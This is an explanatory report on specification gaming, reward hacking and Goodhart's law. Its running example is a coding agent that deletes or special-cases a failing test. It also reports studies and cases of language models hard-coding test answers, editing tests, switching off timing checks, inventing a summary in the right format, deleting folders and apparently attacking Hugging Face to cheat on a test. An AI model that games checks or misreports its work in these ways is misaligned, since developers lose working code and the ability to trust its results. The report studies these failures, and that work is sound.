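# How agents satisfy a goal by an extreme or conspicuous route instead of the intended one: Goodhart's law and specification gaming

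## What is it to reach a goal by the wrong route?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a task but not the purpose of the person who set it. Engineers have seen it in robots, game-playing programs and simulated creatures, and since late 2024 many published cases have come from language models working on software. The pattern is older than computing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing.

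An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, whether a person, a robot or a program. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands, often for long stretches without supervision.

Suppose a developer gives such an agent a project and types "make the failing tests pass". A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Here the code is a function that is meant to check whether a number is prime. It tries divisors one after another but stops one step too early, so it classifies 9 and 25 as prime. The test fails because it runs the function on 9 and gets the wrong answer.

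The agent can fix the bug by correcting the loop. It can instead add a line that returns "not prime" whenever the input is 9, which leaves 25 misclassified, or delete the test so that the test run reports no failures. The results of all three look much the same on the developer's screen.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". In the paper's experiments, models wrote special cases for the exact test inputs, edited tests despite instructions to leave them alone, and redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents had to repair violations of a project's rules, and when they worked alone they commonly removed the feature that broke them.

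### The basic terms

The *intended goal* is what the person who set the task wants, including what they left unsaid. In the example, the developer wants a function that recognises primes and a test that stays in place to catch the next mistake, but typed neither of these. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that the agent pursues or that determines its score. In the example, it is a test run with no failures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives other examples of proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and benchmark scores for competence.

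Correcting the loop is the *ordinary solution*, the one the developer had in mind. Special-casing the number 9 and deleting the test are *shortcuts*, which satisfy the proxy with less work but leave the intended goal unmet.

People use proxies because a proxy usually tracks the real goal. A project whose tests pass normally works. Envisioning's *specification gaming* states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

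How badly the proxy fails depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a process searches for high proxy scores. Generating ten thousand patches and keeping the highest-scoring one exerts much more pressure than writing a single patch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm may miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer meant.

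*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is a common way of applying this pressure. The agent acts, a program or a human judge returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make rewarded behavior more likely. The procedure uses only this number, so if deleting the test earned reward during training, training makes deletion more likely.

A route can surprise people without being wrong. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a pivotal move against the champion Lee Sedol that no expert expected. The move was a good one because AlphaGo's specification matched what its makers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues put such moves on the same spectrum as specification gaming and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart, so in practice someone has to know what the goal was.

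### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is specification gaming directed at a training reward or a test score, though actual usage is looser. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) treats the two terms as near-synonyms and counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but the model's developers or users did not intend it. The paper also notes that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during RL training, while others apply it to exploiting any evaluation, including after training.

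*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward gaming as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The definition covers only the relation between the two reward functions, not what the agent understands.

The broad usage is now common. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, adopts it but cautions that a model receives no reward for cheating on METR's tasks. METR interprets the cheating as evidence of a habit that was rewarded in training.

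*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this reading is plausible but not the only one. The post divides the term into two meanings. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" happens when training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. "Task gaming" happens when a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it. A model may learn to flatter because the reward favours flattery, with no task to cheat on. Training can also produce task gaming even when every reward was accurate, and the post mentions a speculation that persistence learned from sound rewards might later turn into cheating. If so, repairing the reward function would prevent only some task gaming.

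Alex Turner instead distinguishes pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it, from finding unintended solutions to a task. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he objects that an influential 2016 definition covered both, and he holds that nearly everything people have observed is the second kind. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model towards editing its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. One reply raised a case that is hard to place in either category, in which a model whose task was to cut a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero.

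Every usage covers the deleted test if the deletion happens in training and earns reward, but only the broad usage covers it if it happens on a developer's laptop and nobody is scoring the result. If the developer had typed "fix the bug", deleting the test would satisfy the check that the developer is likely to run, but not even the literal request.

### What makes a route stand out

When an agent can satisfy a stated goal in several ways, the *salient route* is the one that stands out to it. This report uses the phrase as a descriptive label, not as an established technical term. It covers three situations that need separate explanations: the route may score highest, the agent's search may find it first, or the context may point to it.

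The size of a score matters when the agent, or the process that trains it, compares candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast piece of numerical code. The model's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate. It appeared to run almost infinitely fast, which gave it a score that no program that did the computation itself could match.

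The prime-number example is different, because the repair, the special case and the deletion all give a test run without failures. They score equally on the proxy, so the score cannot explain which one the agent picks, but the order in which it tries them can. An agent that stops once the failures disappear will never reach the repair if it tries the deletion first. Training can have the same effect over a longer period. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid-world safety puzzles into text and ran language models on them. Further RL on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of safety. Their explanation is that the models were competent enough at the start to lock into a locally rewarding strategy before discovering a safer one.

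The files an agent can see can affect which route it takes to a goal. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark for studying reward hacking in which the agent's folder holds the problem statement, a blank solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent may edit all four, so it doesn't have to search for a shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the scoring script, which checked only the format of the answers, and then made up a summary of the missing article in the right format. METR suspects that seeing the scoring code may prime a model to consider this kind of solution, but it also allows that the tasks with visible scoring code may simply have been harder.

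A conspicuous route need not be an extreme one. An *extreme solution* scores highest by pushing some feature of the world far outside its usual range. Deleting a test is not extreme in this sense, because programmers do it all the time and the command takes a second to type. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, by contrast, an AI with the goal of making humans smile covers the world in tiny smiling faces. This outcome is extreme, and no agent would stumble on it, because reaching it takes enormous power and a long plan. So we can't explain the deleted test just by explaining why maxima are strange, or explain the smiling faces by how easy they are to find.

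### Failures that look similar

An agent can miss the intended goal without gaming anything. The simplest case is incompetence, where the agent tries to correct the loop, gets it wrong, and the test still fails. Gaming produces a good score and a bad result, while incompetence usually produces a bad score as well. To tell them apart, Gabor and colleagues hold back some of the test cases. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspected of gaming, while one that fails the visible tests is probably a genuine attempt that failed. This method is imperfect, because genuine attempts sometimes miss a rare case among the hidden tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. Misunderstanding can also make an agent look better than it is. Çağatan and Zhao found that some apparently safe behaviour came from a model's confusion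 about the task.

Honest misreading is harder to distinguish from gaming because requests are often ambiguous. If a failing test is left over from a feature the developer has retired, deleting it is right, and an agent that wrongly assumes this is the case has misunderstood what the developer wanted. In EvilGenie, nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hard-coded answers in four of those nine, but in only one of the 145 clear problems. Nine is a small sample, but some of those problems were practically impossible to pass any other way, so calling that cheating seems harsh. Deleting a testing script can also be innocent. In six runs, Google's Gemini did so after writing a correct solution, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up.

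Misreading the goal is a poor explanation when the agent can tell that the user meant a different route. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast numerical code fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. But specification gaming does not require that understanding, since older game-playing agents gamed their scores with no notion of what their designers wanted.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is sound but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. In the standard example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a video game agent receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gave the first demonstrations, stresses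 that the agent is still skilled at getting through the level but pursues the wrong goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show how pursuing the wrong goal differs from incompetence within a single game. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. The distinction matters in practice because better planning fixes incompetence but can worsen the pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that an agent with a more accurate picture of the world may only pursue its wrong goal more competently.

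The penalties also distinguish this failure from gaming. The agent that deletes a test scores well on its proxy, whereas the agent that followed the bad partner scored very badly on a reward that was correct throughout. A coding agent would misgeneralise if, for example, every bug in its training had been in the most recently edited file and it had learned to rewrite that file whatever the problem. Given a bug in another file, it would competently rewrite the wrong one, and the test would still fail.

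Real cases are not always easy to classify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a flawed specification and a wrongly learned goal can occur together. In another case, an image model meant to detect pneumonia learned instead to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but the model learned by imitating labelled examples, without RL, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the labels were correct, Shah and colleagues' definition seems to fit the case better.

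## What do the collected examples show?

Most of the standard examples of specification gaming come from a few collections that researchers published between 2018 and 2020. In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, merged several older lists into a public spreadsheet of 30 cases and invited anyone to submit more. She screens the submissions because a system can surprise its makers without exploiting a flaw in its stated goal. Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 cases in April 2020, and a later copy of the spreadsheet has about 70 rows.

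*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from a single field, digital evolution. In this field, a program generates many variants of a design, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, and copies the best scorers with small random changes to make the next generation. The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with their submitters as co-authors. Not all 32 are about gaming. Some describe sound solutions that nobody had expected, and others describe evolved designs that resembled living things.

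The cases below are historical, and the oldest dates from 1994. They are grouped by what went wrong, though several fit more than one group.

### Satisfying the wording

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and intended it to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, but the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could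 have by completing the course normally.

Whether the boat's behavior is a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing a learning algorithm should be pleased, because the algorithm found more reward than anyone expected. The behavior is a problem only for someone who wants the boat to race, and the fault was in the reward.

A robot arm in a 2017 experiment had to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The proxy for success was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and setting it on the blue one, which is fairly difficult, the agent turned the red block upside down so that its bottom face was on top, and collected the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face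 to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to leave out one of these conditions until a flipped block makes them obvious.

GenProg is the older example that most resembles today's coding agents. It repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests a changed program passes. Lehman and colleagues report that when MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. This passed because the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and an empty list has no numbers out of order.

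In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others because it had nothing left to compare their output against. When a different project limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

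Deleting the files was much like deleting the test in the prime-number example, although GenProg only varied code at random and kept whatever scored well.

### Pushing a free variable to an extreme

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to move over land, so he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for limbs or snake-like motions but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed, and some creatures somersaulted to go a little further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

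Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored the creatures by how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground, which ruled out the tower but still rewarded a long body. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, because creatures made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

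Engineers have also used evolutionary algorithms to design systems of lenses. In one such problem, an evolved design outperformed, by a factor of two, two families of solutions that an earlier method had identified as probably the best possible. The design met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out, but the next result broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

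Lehman and colleagues conclude from both the lens and the carbon atoms that experts leave much of their knowledge out of a fitness function, because the solutions it would exclude are too ridiculous to occur to them. For example, an optical engineer would not need to tell another optical engineer to avoid a 20-metre lens.

### Exploiting a bug

In 1997 a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The goal was to play well, and the proxy for that was winning. One entry was a neural network produced by evolution. Its move encoding allowed it to play on extremely distant squares, and evolution favoured networks that did so immediately. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

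In the same year, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the braking cable that stops aircraft on a carrier's deck. He wanted a quick, smooth stop that put little stress on the aircraft and its pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but suspiciously good solutions appeared almost immediately. The software was applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to a landing that no real aircraft could have survived.

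A team at the University of Freiburg found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about. After their agent completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, the game did not advance to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points as it wandered about. The exploit raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

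Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases matter outside simulators, even though the physical world has no simulator bugs. They discuss a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the bug it exploited is only one example of a false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For instance, the designers of a system for directing traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

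The tic-tac-toe tournament already supported them, because the bug was in other people's programs, not in a physics simulation. A far more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face over the internet. Rogero reports that they apparently did this to cheat on a test.

### Fooling the evaluator

People can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one, so some researchers train agents on a person's judgements of their behaviour instead of a formula. In a 2017 experiment, the intended goal was for a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and the proxy was the judgement of a person watching through a camera. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. This worked because the person could judge only what the camera showed.

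Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He set up the system to pause at each mutation, run the mutant in a separate test environment and eliminate it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rates began to rise again. Every test used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

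Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal environment, but the copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so one that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The organisms were short programs under selection, so "fooling" describes their effect on the test and doesn't imply intention.

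### Extreme, or just easy to find?

The 20-metre lens, the carbon atoms at a single point and the tall creatures are clearly extreme solutions. The flipped Lego block, the hand in front of the camera and the program that returns an empty list are shortcuts rather than extremes, attractive because they took less work than the task. The boat is also a poor example of an extreme, since it drove in circles at ordinary speeds and scored only a fifth higher than human players. It does show that an agent can leave the course in pursuit of a high score.

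A solution can be both extreme and easy to find. Lehman and colleagues explain that Sims's creatures evolved tall bodies that fell over because such bodies are simpler to evolve than ones that walk. Feldt's braking software, which used an absurdly large force, also appeared almost at once.

The distant tic-tac-toe move is harder to classify. Its coordinates were extreme, but the score did not reward distance itself, and any square far enough away to crash the opponent would have worked. The Q\*bert agent did nothing more extreme than hop around on platforms to trigger the bug, which human players had apparently not found in decades.

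An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici shows what makes a solution easy to find. They evolved controllers for small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, which had to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each sensor controls the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards it in lopsided circles. The researchers examined the possible settings and found that an extremely large share produced spinning, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance needed for the textbook behaviour. A search that starts at random will therefore usually find spinning first.

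The spinning robots did reach the light, so spinning was not a shortcut. It also worked at higher speeds and made the robots less likely to get stuck in corners. The size of the target can therefore determine which route a search finds, whether or not that route is a good one. Rogero similarly describes the early gaming cases as high-scoring behaviour that simple algorithms found "more or less by accident" and that training then reinforced.

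The collected examples give good support to the claim that maximising can drive a design to absurd values, but several of the most famous ones don't need that explanation.

### What the collections can prove

The collections are strong evidence that specification gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues took their accounts from the researchers who had run the experiments, and checked them. The cases come from unrelated projects over more than two decades, with different algorithms and kinds of task, so no single laboratory's mistake can account for them. The collections also show the range of forms that specification gaming takes. Krakovna has observed that fifty cases, each with a loophole that looks obvious only in hindsight, make it less persuasive to reply that the designer should have specified the reward better, which is how people usually respond to the Lego block example.

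The collected examples cannot show how often specification gaming happens, because nobody recorded the number of experiments in which it could have occurred. The editors chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, but that ratio measures only how selective they were, since it leaves out the thousands of runs that went as planned or were never reported. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises people. Their impression deserves some weight because they are experienced practitioners, but they also say that measuring the prevalence of surprise is work for the future.

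It is also unclear in which direction the collections mislead. Scientific papers usually report only the final, successful experiment and leave out the loopholes researchers fixed along the way, which makes gaming look rarer than it is. But a call for surprising stories attracts the most surprising ones, and an editor then picks the best of those. People are more likely to send in a story about a creature that somersaults on a pole than one about a program that special-cases one input. The collections therefore probably overstate the share of extreme solutions and understate the share of ordinary shortcuts.

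Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), an essay on a science blog, sorts the entries in Krakovna's list into types and describes agents killing themselves as "another common exploit". In its three examples, an agent playing Road Runner dies at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second, a program playing Bubble Bobble dies to reappear somewhere more useful, and simulated creatures gain energy by suffocating themselves. The essay also suggests that an AI that wants to die would be safe, because it would promptly kill itself if it ever took power.

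Three entries in a hand-picked list of about 70 do not show that the exploit is common. Nor was any of these agents seeking an end to its activity. Dying helped each of them because of what the game did next, whether that was a better position, more energy or a loss avoided. The same was true of a second exploit by Lehman and colleagues' Q\*bert agent, which lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy and, through a bug, did not deduct a life, so the agent could repeat this until the time limit. There may be a better case for AI systems with the goal of being shut down, and *Shutdown-Seeking AI* makes one on other grounds, partly that a reward for shutting down is comparatively easy to define.

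Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a much larger collection from 2026, presents 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. The project gathered them from public posts on sites such as GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the forum Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and the project published those for which the model's confidence in its chosen category was at least 0.9. This score does not establish that the reported event happened, and the project describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events."

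Despite the project's name, only 217 of the reports, or 6.0 percent, are labeled "reward hacking". The labels "metric spoofing", with 87 reports, and "test tampering", with 45, would also count as gaming in the broad sense. Since one report can have several labels, these three cover at most 349 reports, just under 10 percent. The largest category is "overeagerness", at 43.4 percent. An agent that does more than its user asked may be gaming a proxy, or it may have misjudged the request, and readers often can't tell which from a short forum complaint.

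The 6 percent is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without a post. Like the older lists, it therefore cannot show how often agents cheat. Estimating that rate for language-model agents takes experiments that count every attempt, and several groups have run these since 2025. Unlike the anecdotes, the corpus shows ordinary use. The language model rated 40.7 percent of the incidents as negligible, 38.1 percent as minor and 3.4 percent as severe.

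Even the proportions within the corpus depend on what users notice. "Destructive actions" account for 17.2 percent of the reports, nearly three times the share for reward hacking. A developer quickly notices that an agent has wiped a folder, but if the agent has added a line to a prime checker that returns "not prime" for 9, the tests pass and the developer sees no wrong result until someone tries 25.

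## How does Goodhart's law explain the failure?

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. A country's money supply can be measured in several ways, and each bank chose the measure whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but in most countries the relationship failed worst for the measure the central bank had targeted.

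At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He explains that a target gives people an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. For banking, McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. Goodhart adds that the authorities want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice.

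The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point slightly earlier. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in May 1974, he argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process they want it to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two discoveries as independent.

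The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) discusses audits of British universities, and the sentence restates a line Keith Hoskin had written the year before.

The versions of Goodhart's law make different claims. Strathern's leaves out Goodhart's mention of "pressure", so it sounds as if a measure fails the moment someone adopts it as a target. Goodhart and Strathern claim only that the measure becomes less informative, whereas Campbell claims that using it damages the thing measured. Only Campbell's claim nearly describes an agent that deletes a test, but he doesn't explain how the damage happens.

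### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that people use the law's name for at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops this idea more fully. It defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it calls the four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

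### Regressional: selecting for luck

In the *regressional* case, choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score also selects for error in the score. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 versions of the prime-checking function, times each one once on a busy computer and keeps the one with the shortest time. Other programs slow some runs more than others, so the winner is probably a fast version whose run was also slowed less than most.

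Let V be a version's true value, here its real speed, and let E be the measurement error. The proxy score is U = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Variances add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best proxy score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.58. V and E have equal variance, so on average each supplies half of any given score. The winner has an expected true value of about 2.29, and the other 2.29 is luck. An agent that could see the real speeds would have got about 3.24 on average.

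The winner's expected true value of 2.29 is only half its score of 4.58, but it is still a good result. A version picked at random averages 0, and a version with a true value of 2.29 is better than about 99 percent of the others. The chance that the winner is worse than average is about one in a thousand. Searching more candidates also helps. With a million, the winner's expected true value rises to about 3.44, although the luck in its score rises by the same amount.

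In this model, a noisier proxy lowers the winner's expected true value, which equals the best true value on offer multiplied by the correlation between proxy and true value. That correlation is 0.71 here. If the error had three times the spread, the correlation would be 0.32 and the winner would average about 1.03. The expected value stays above 0 as long as the correlation is positive. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest proxy score is still the best strategy in such a case.

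Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure can avoid it. But if the errors are normal and equally spread, it can't by itself make the result of a search worse for the goal than a random choice. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones are much more common, the gain from searching can shrink towards zero. It can't fall below zero as long as the errors are independent of true value and have the same distribution for every candidate.

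### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

*Extremal* failure happens when selecting for a high score leads to situations unlike those in which people saw the proxy work. For example, very tall people tend to be better at basketball. The tallest person in a large crowd probably isn't its best player because of the regressional effect. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, so the usual relationship between height and skill no longer applied to him.

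Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only over the range its designers observed. Suppose the real usefulness of an agent's written answers is 10x − x², where x is their length in hundreds of words. People who have seen only answers of about 100 words might reasonably score them as 10x, because at x = 1 the proxy gives 10 and the real value is 9. An agent that can write up to 2,000 words will then write all 2,000, for a proxy score of 200 and a real value of −200. The best answer is 500 words long and has a real value of 25.

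In a *regime change*, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes closely resemble this case, because the simulator recorded the force accurately only up to the largest number it could store.

Both kinds can produce a perverse result without any measurement noise. The danger grows with optimisation pressure, since a weak search would probably stay within the range where the proxy works.

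### Causal: acting on the measure

A proxy can also fail because someone acts on it directly. People trust test results because they have usually seen working code produce passing tests. An agent that deletes the failing test produces the same clean report without fixing the code, so the report is no longer evidence about the code. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *metric manipulation* and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades.

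It is one of three forms of *causal* failure in their paper. In an *intermediary intervention*, the agent changes a step between the goal and the measure. For example, a correct function makes the tests pass, the passing tests write a line to a log file, and the developer reads the log. If the agent writes that line itself, the function and the tests are unchanged, but what the developer sees no longer depends on them. In a *shared cause intervention*, someone changes a factor that affects both the goal and the measure. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique may raise their scores on two tests, but each score will then predict the other less well.

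Regressional and extremal failures can arise from choosing among existing options, while causal failure arises when an agent's actions change the relationship between the measure and the goal. If a developer has 1,000 finished patches and none can alter the tests, choosing one that passes doesn't change how passing tests relates to working code. An agent that can alter the tests can break that relationship by making them pass without making the code work.

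Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure needs no mistake about how things work. Their example is someone who uses a sound model of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* instead calls causal failure "always a mistake of understanding". Manheim and Garrabrant's view fits coding agents better. When OpenAI's o3 model switched off the accurate timing of its program in METR's test, it could also tell that its plan wasn't what the user intended.

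In the same post, Manheim expected causal failures to appear once people deployed AI systems in complex environments, rather than in limited tests, where people choose the available actions with the causes in mind. Agents that can edit their own tests partly support his prediction. But GenProg deleted the files of correct answers in a research experiment years earlier, which suggests that access to the measure matters more than deployment.

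### Adversarial: two parties with different goals

The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party, not necessarily hostile, whose goal differs from that of the person using the proxy. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Goodhart's banks are another example, since they had their own reasons for inventing new assets.

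In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, an incentive adds the proxy to the agent's existing goals. The agent then changes a cause of the proxy that the person in charge had treated as fixed. In reinforcement learning, the incentive is the reward for passing tests, and the cause is the contents of the test file, which the developer assumed would stay the same.

An agent can also exploit a selection that someone else will make. Suppose an agent offers a developer 20 patches, knowing that the developer will take the one with the best measured speed. If the agent also wants the project to depend on a certain paid service, it can make sure that the patches with the best timings call that service. The developer will then add the dependency just by picking the patch with the best timing.

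Deleting the test can therefore count as a causal or an adversarial failure. If the agent is only the developer's tool, the developer has in effect interfered with their own measure, which is a causal failure. If training has given the agent a goal of its own, the deletion is a cobra effect, which is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly classify a teacher who changes grades by whether the teacher set the goal or is working under someone else's incentive.

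Critics find the adversarial category too broad and doubt that the regressional one is a case of Goodhart's law. The second objection seems fair, because the relationship between proxy and true value doesn't collapse in the timing example. Manheim agreed, in a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work.

### Goodhart's Curse

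Auctions have a version of the regressional effect called the winner's curse. If every bidder makes an unbiased guess at what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler extended this in 2006 to any choice among estimated options and called it the *optimiser's curse*. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chooser has probably overrated the option with the highest estimate, and the expected error grows with the number of options.

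The curse gets worse when some estimates are much less certain than others, and error alone can then produce a perverse result. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions each lose $20, but the agent knows so little about them that the standard deviation is $100. At least one of these five will probably be overestimated enough to look best, so an agent that takes the highest estimate will pick a losing action about nine times in ten.

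Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of MIRI, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's Curse*. Suppose people try to give a powerful AI their true values, V, and it ends up with an approximation, U. When it searches for outcomes with a very high U, it will tend to find ones where U is higher than V, because large values of U are unusually common where the approximation is wrong. Yudkowsky compares the AI to a genie that finds the loophole in a wish without any ill will. A more capable AI searches a larger space and can find smaller mistakes.

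The optimiser's curse alone would make such an outcome disappointing. The conclusion that it would be terrible also depends on what Yudkowsky calls the fragility of value, the idea that human values have many parts and that leaving out one can remove nearly everything worthwhile. If value were robust, a slightly wrong U would usually lead to only a slightly worse world.

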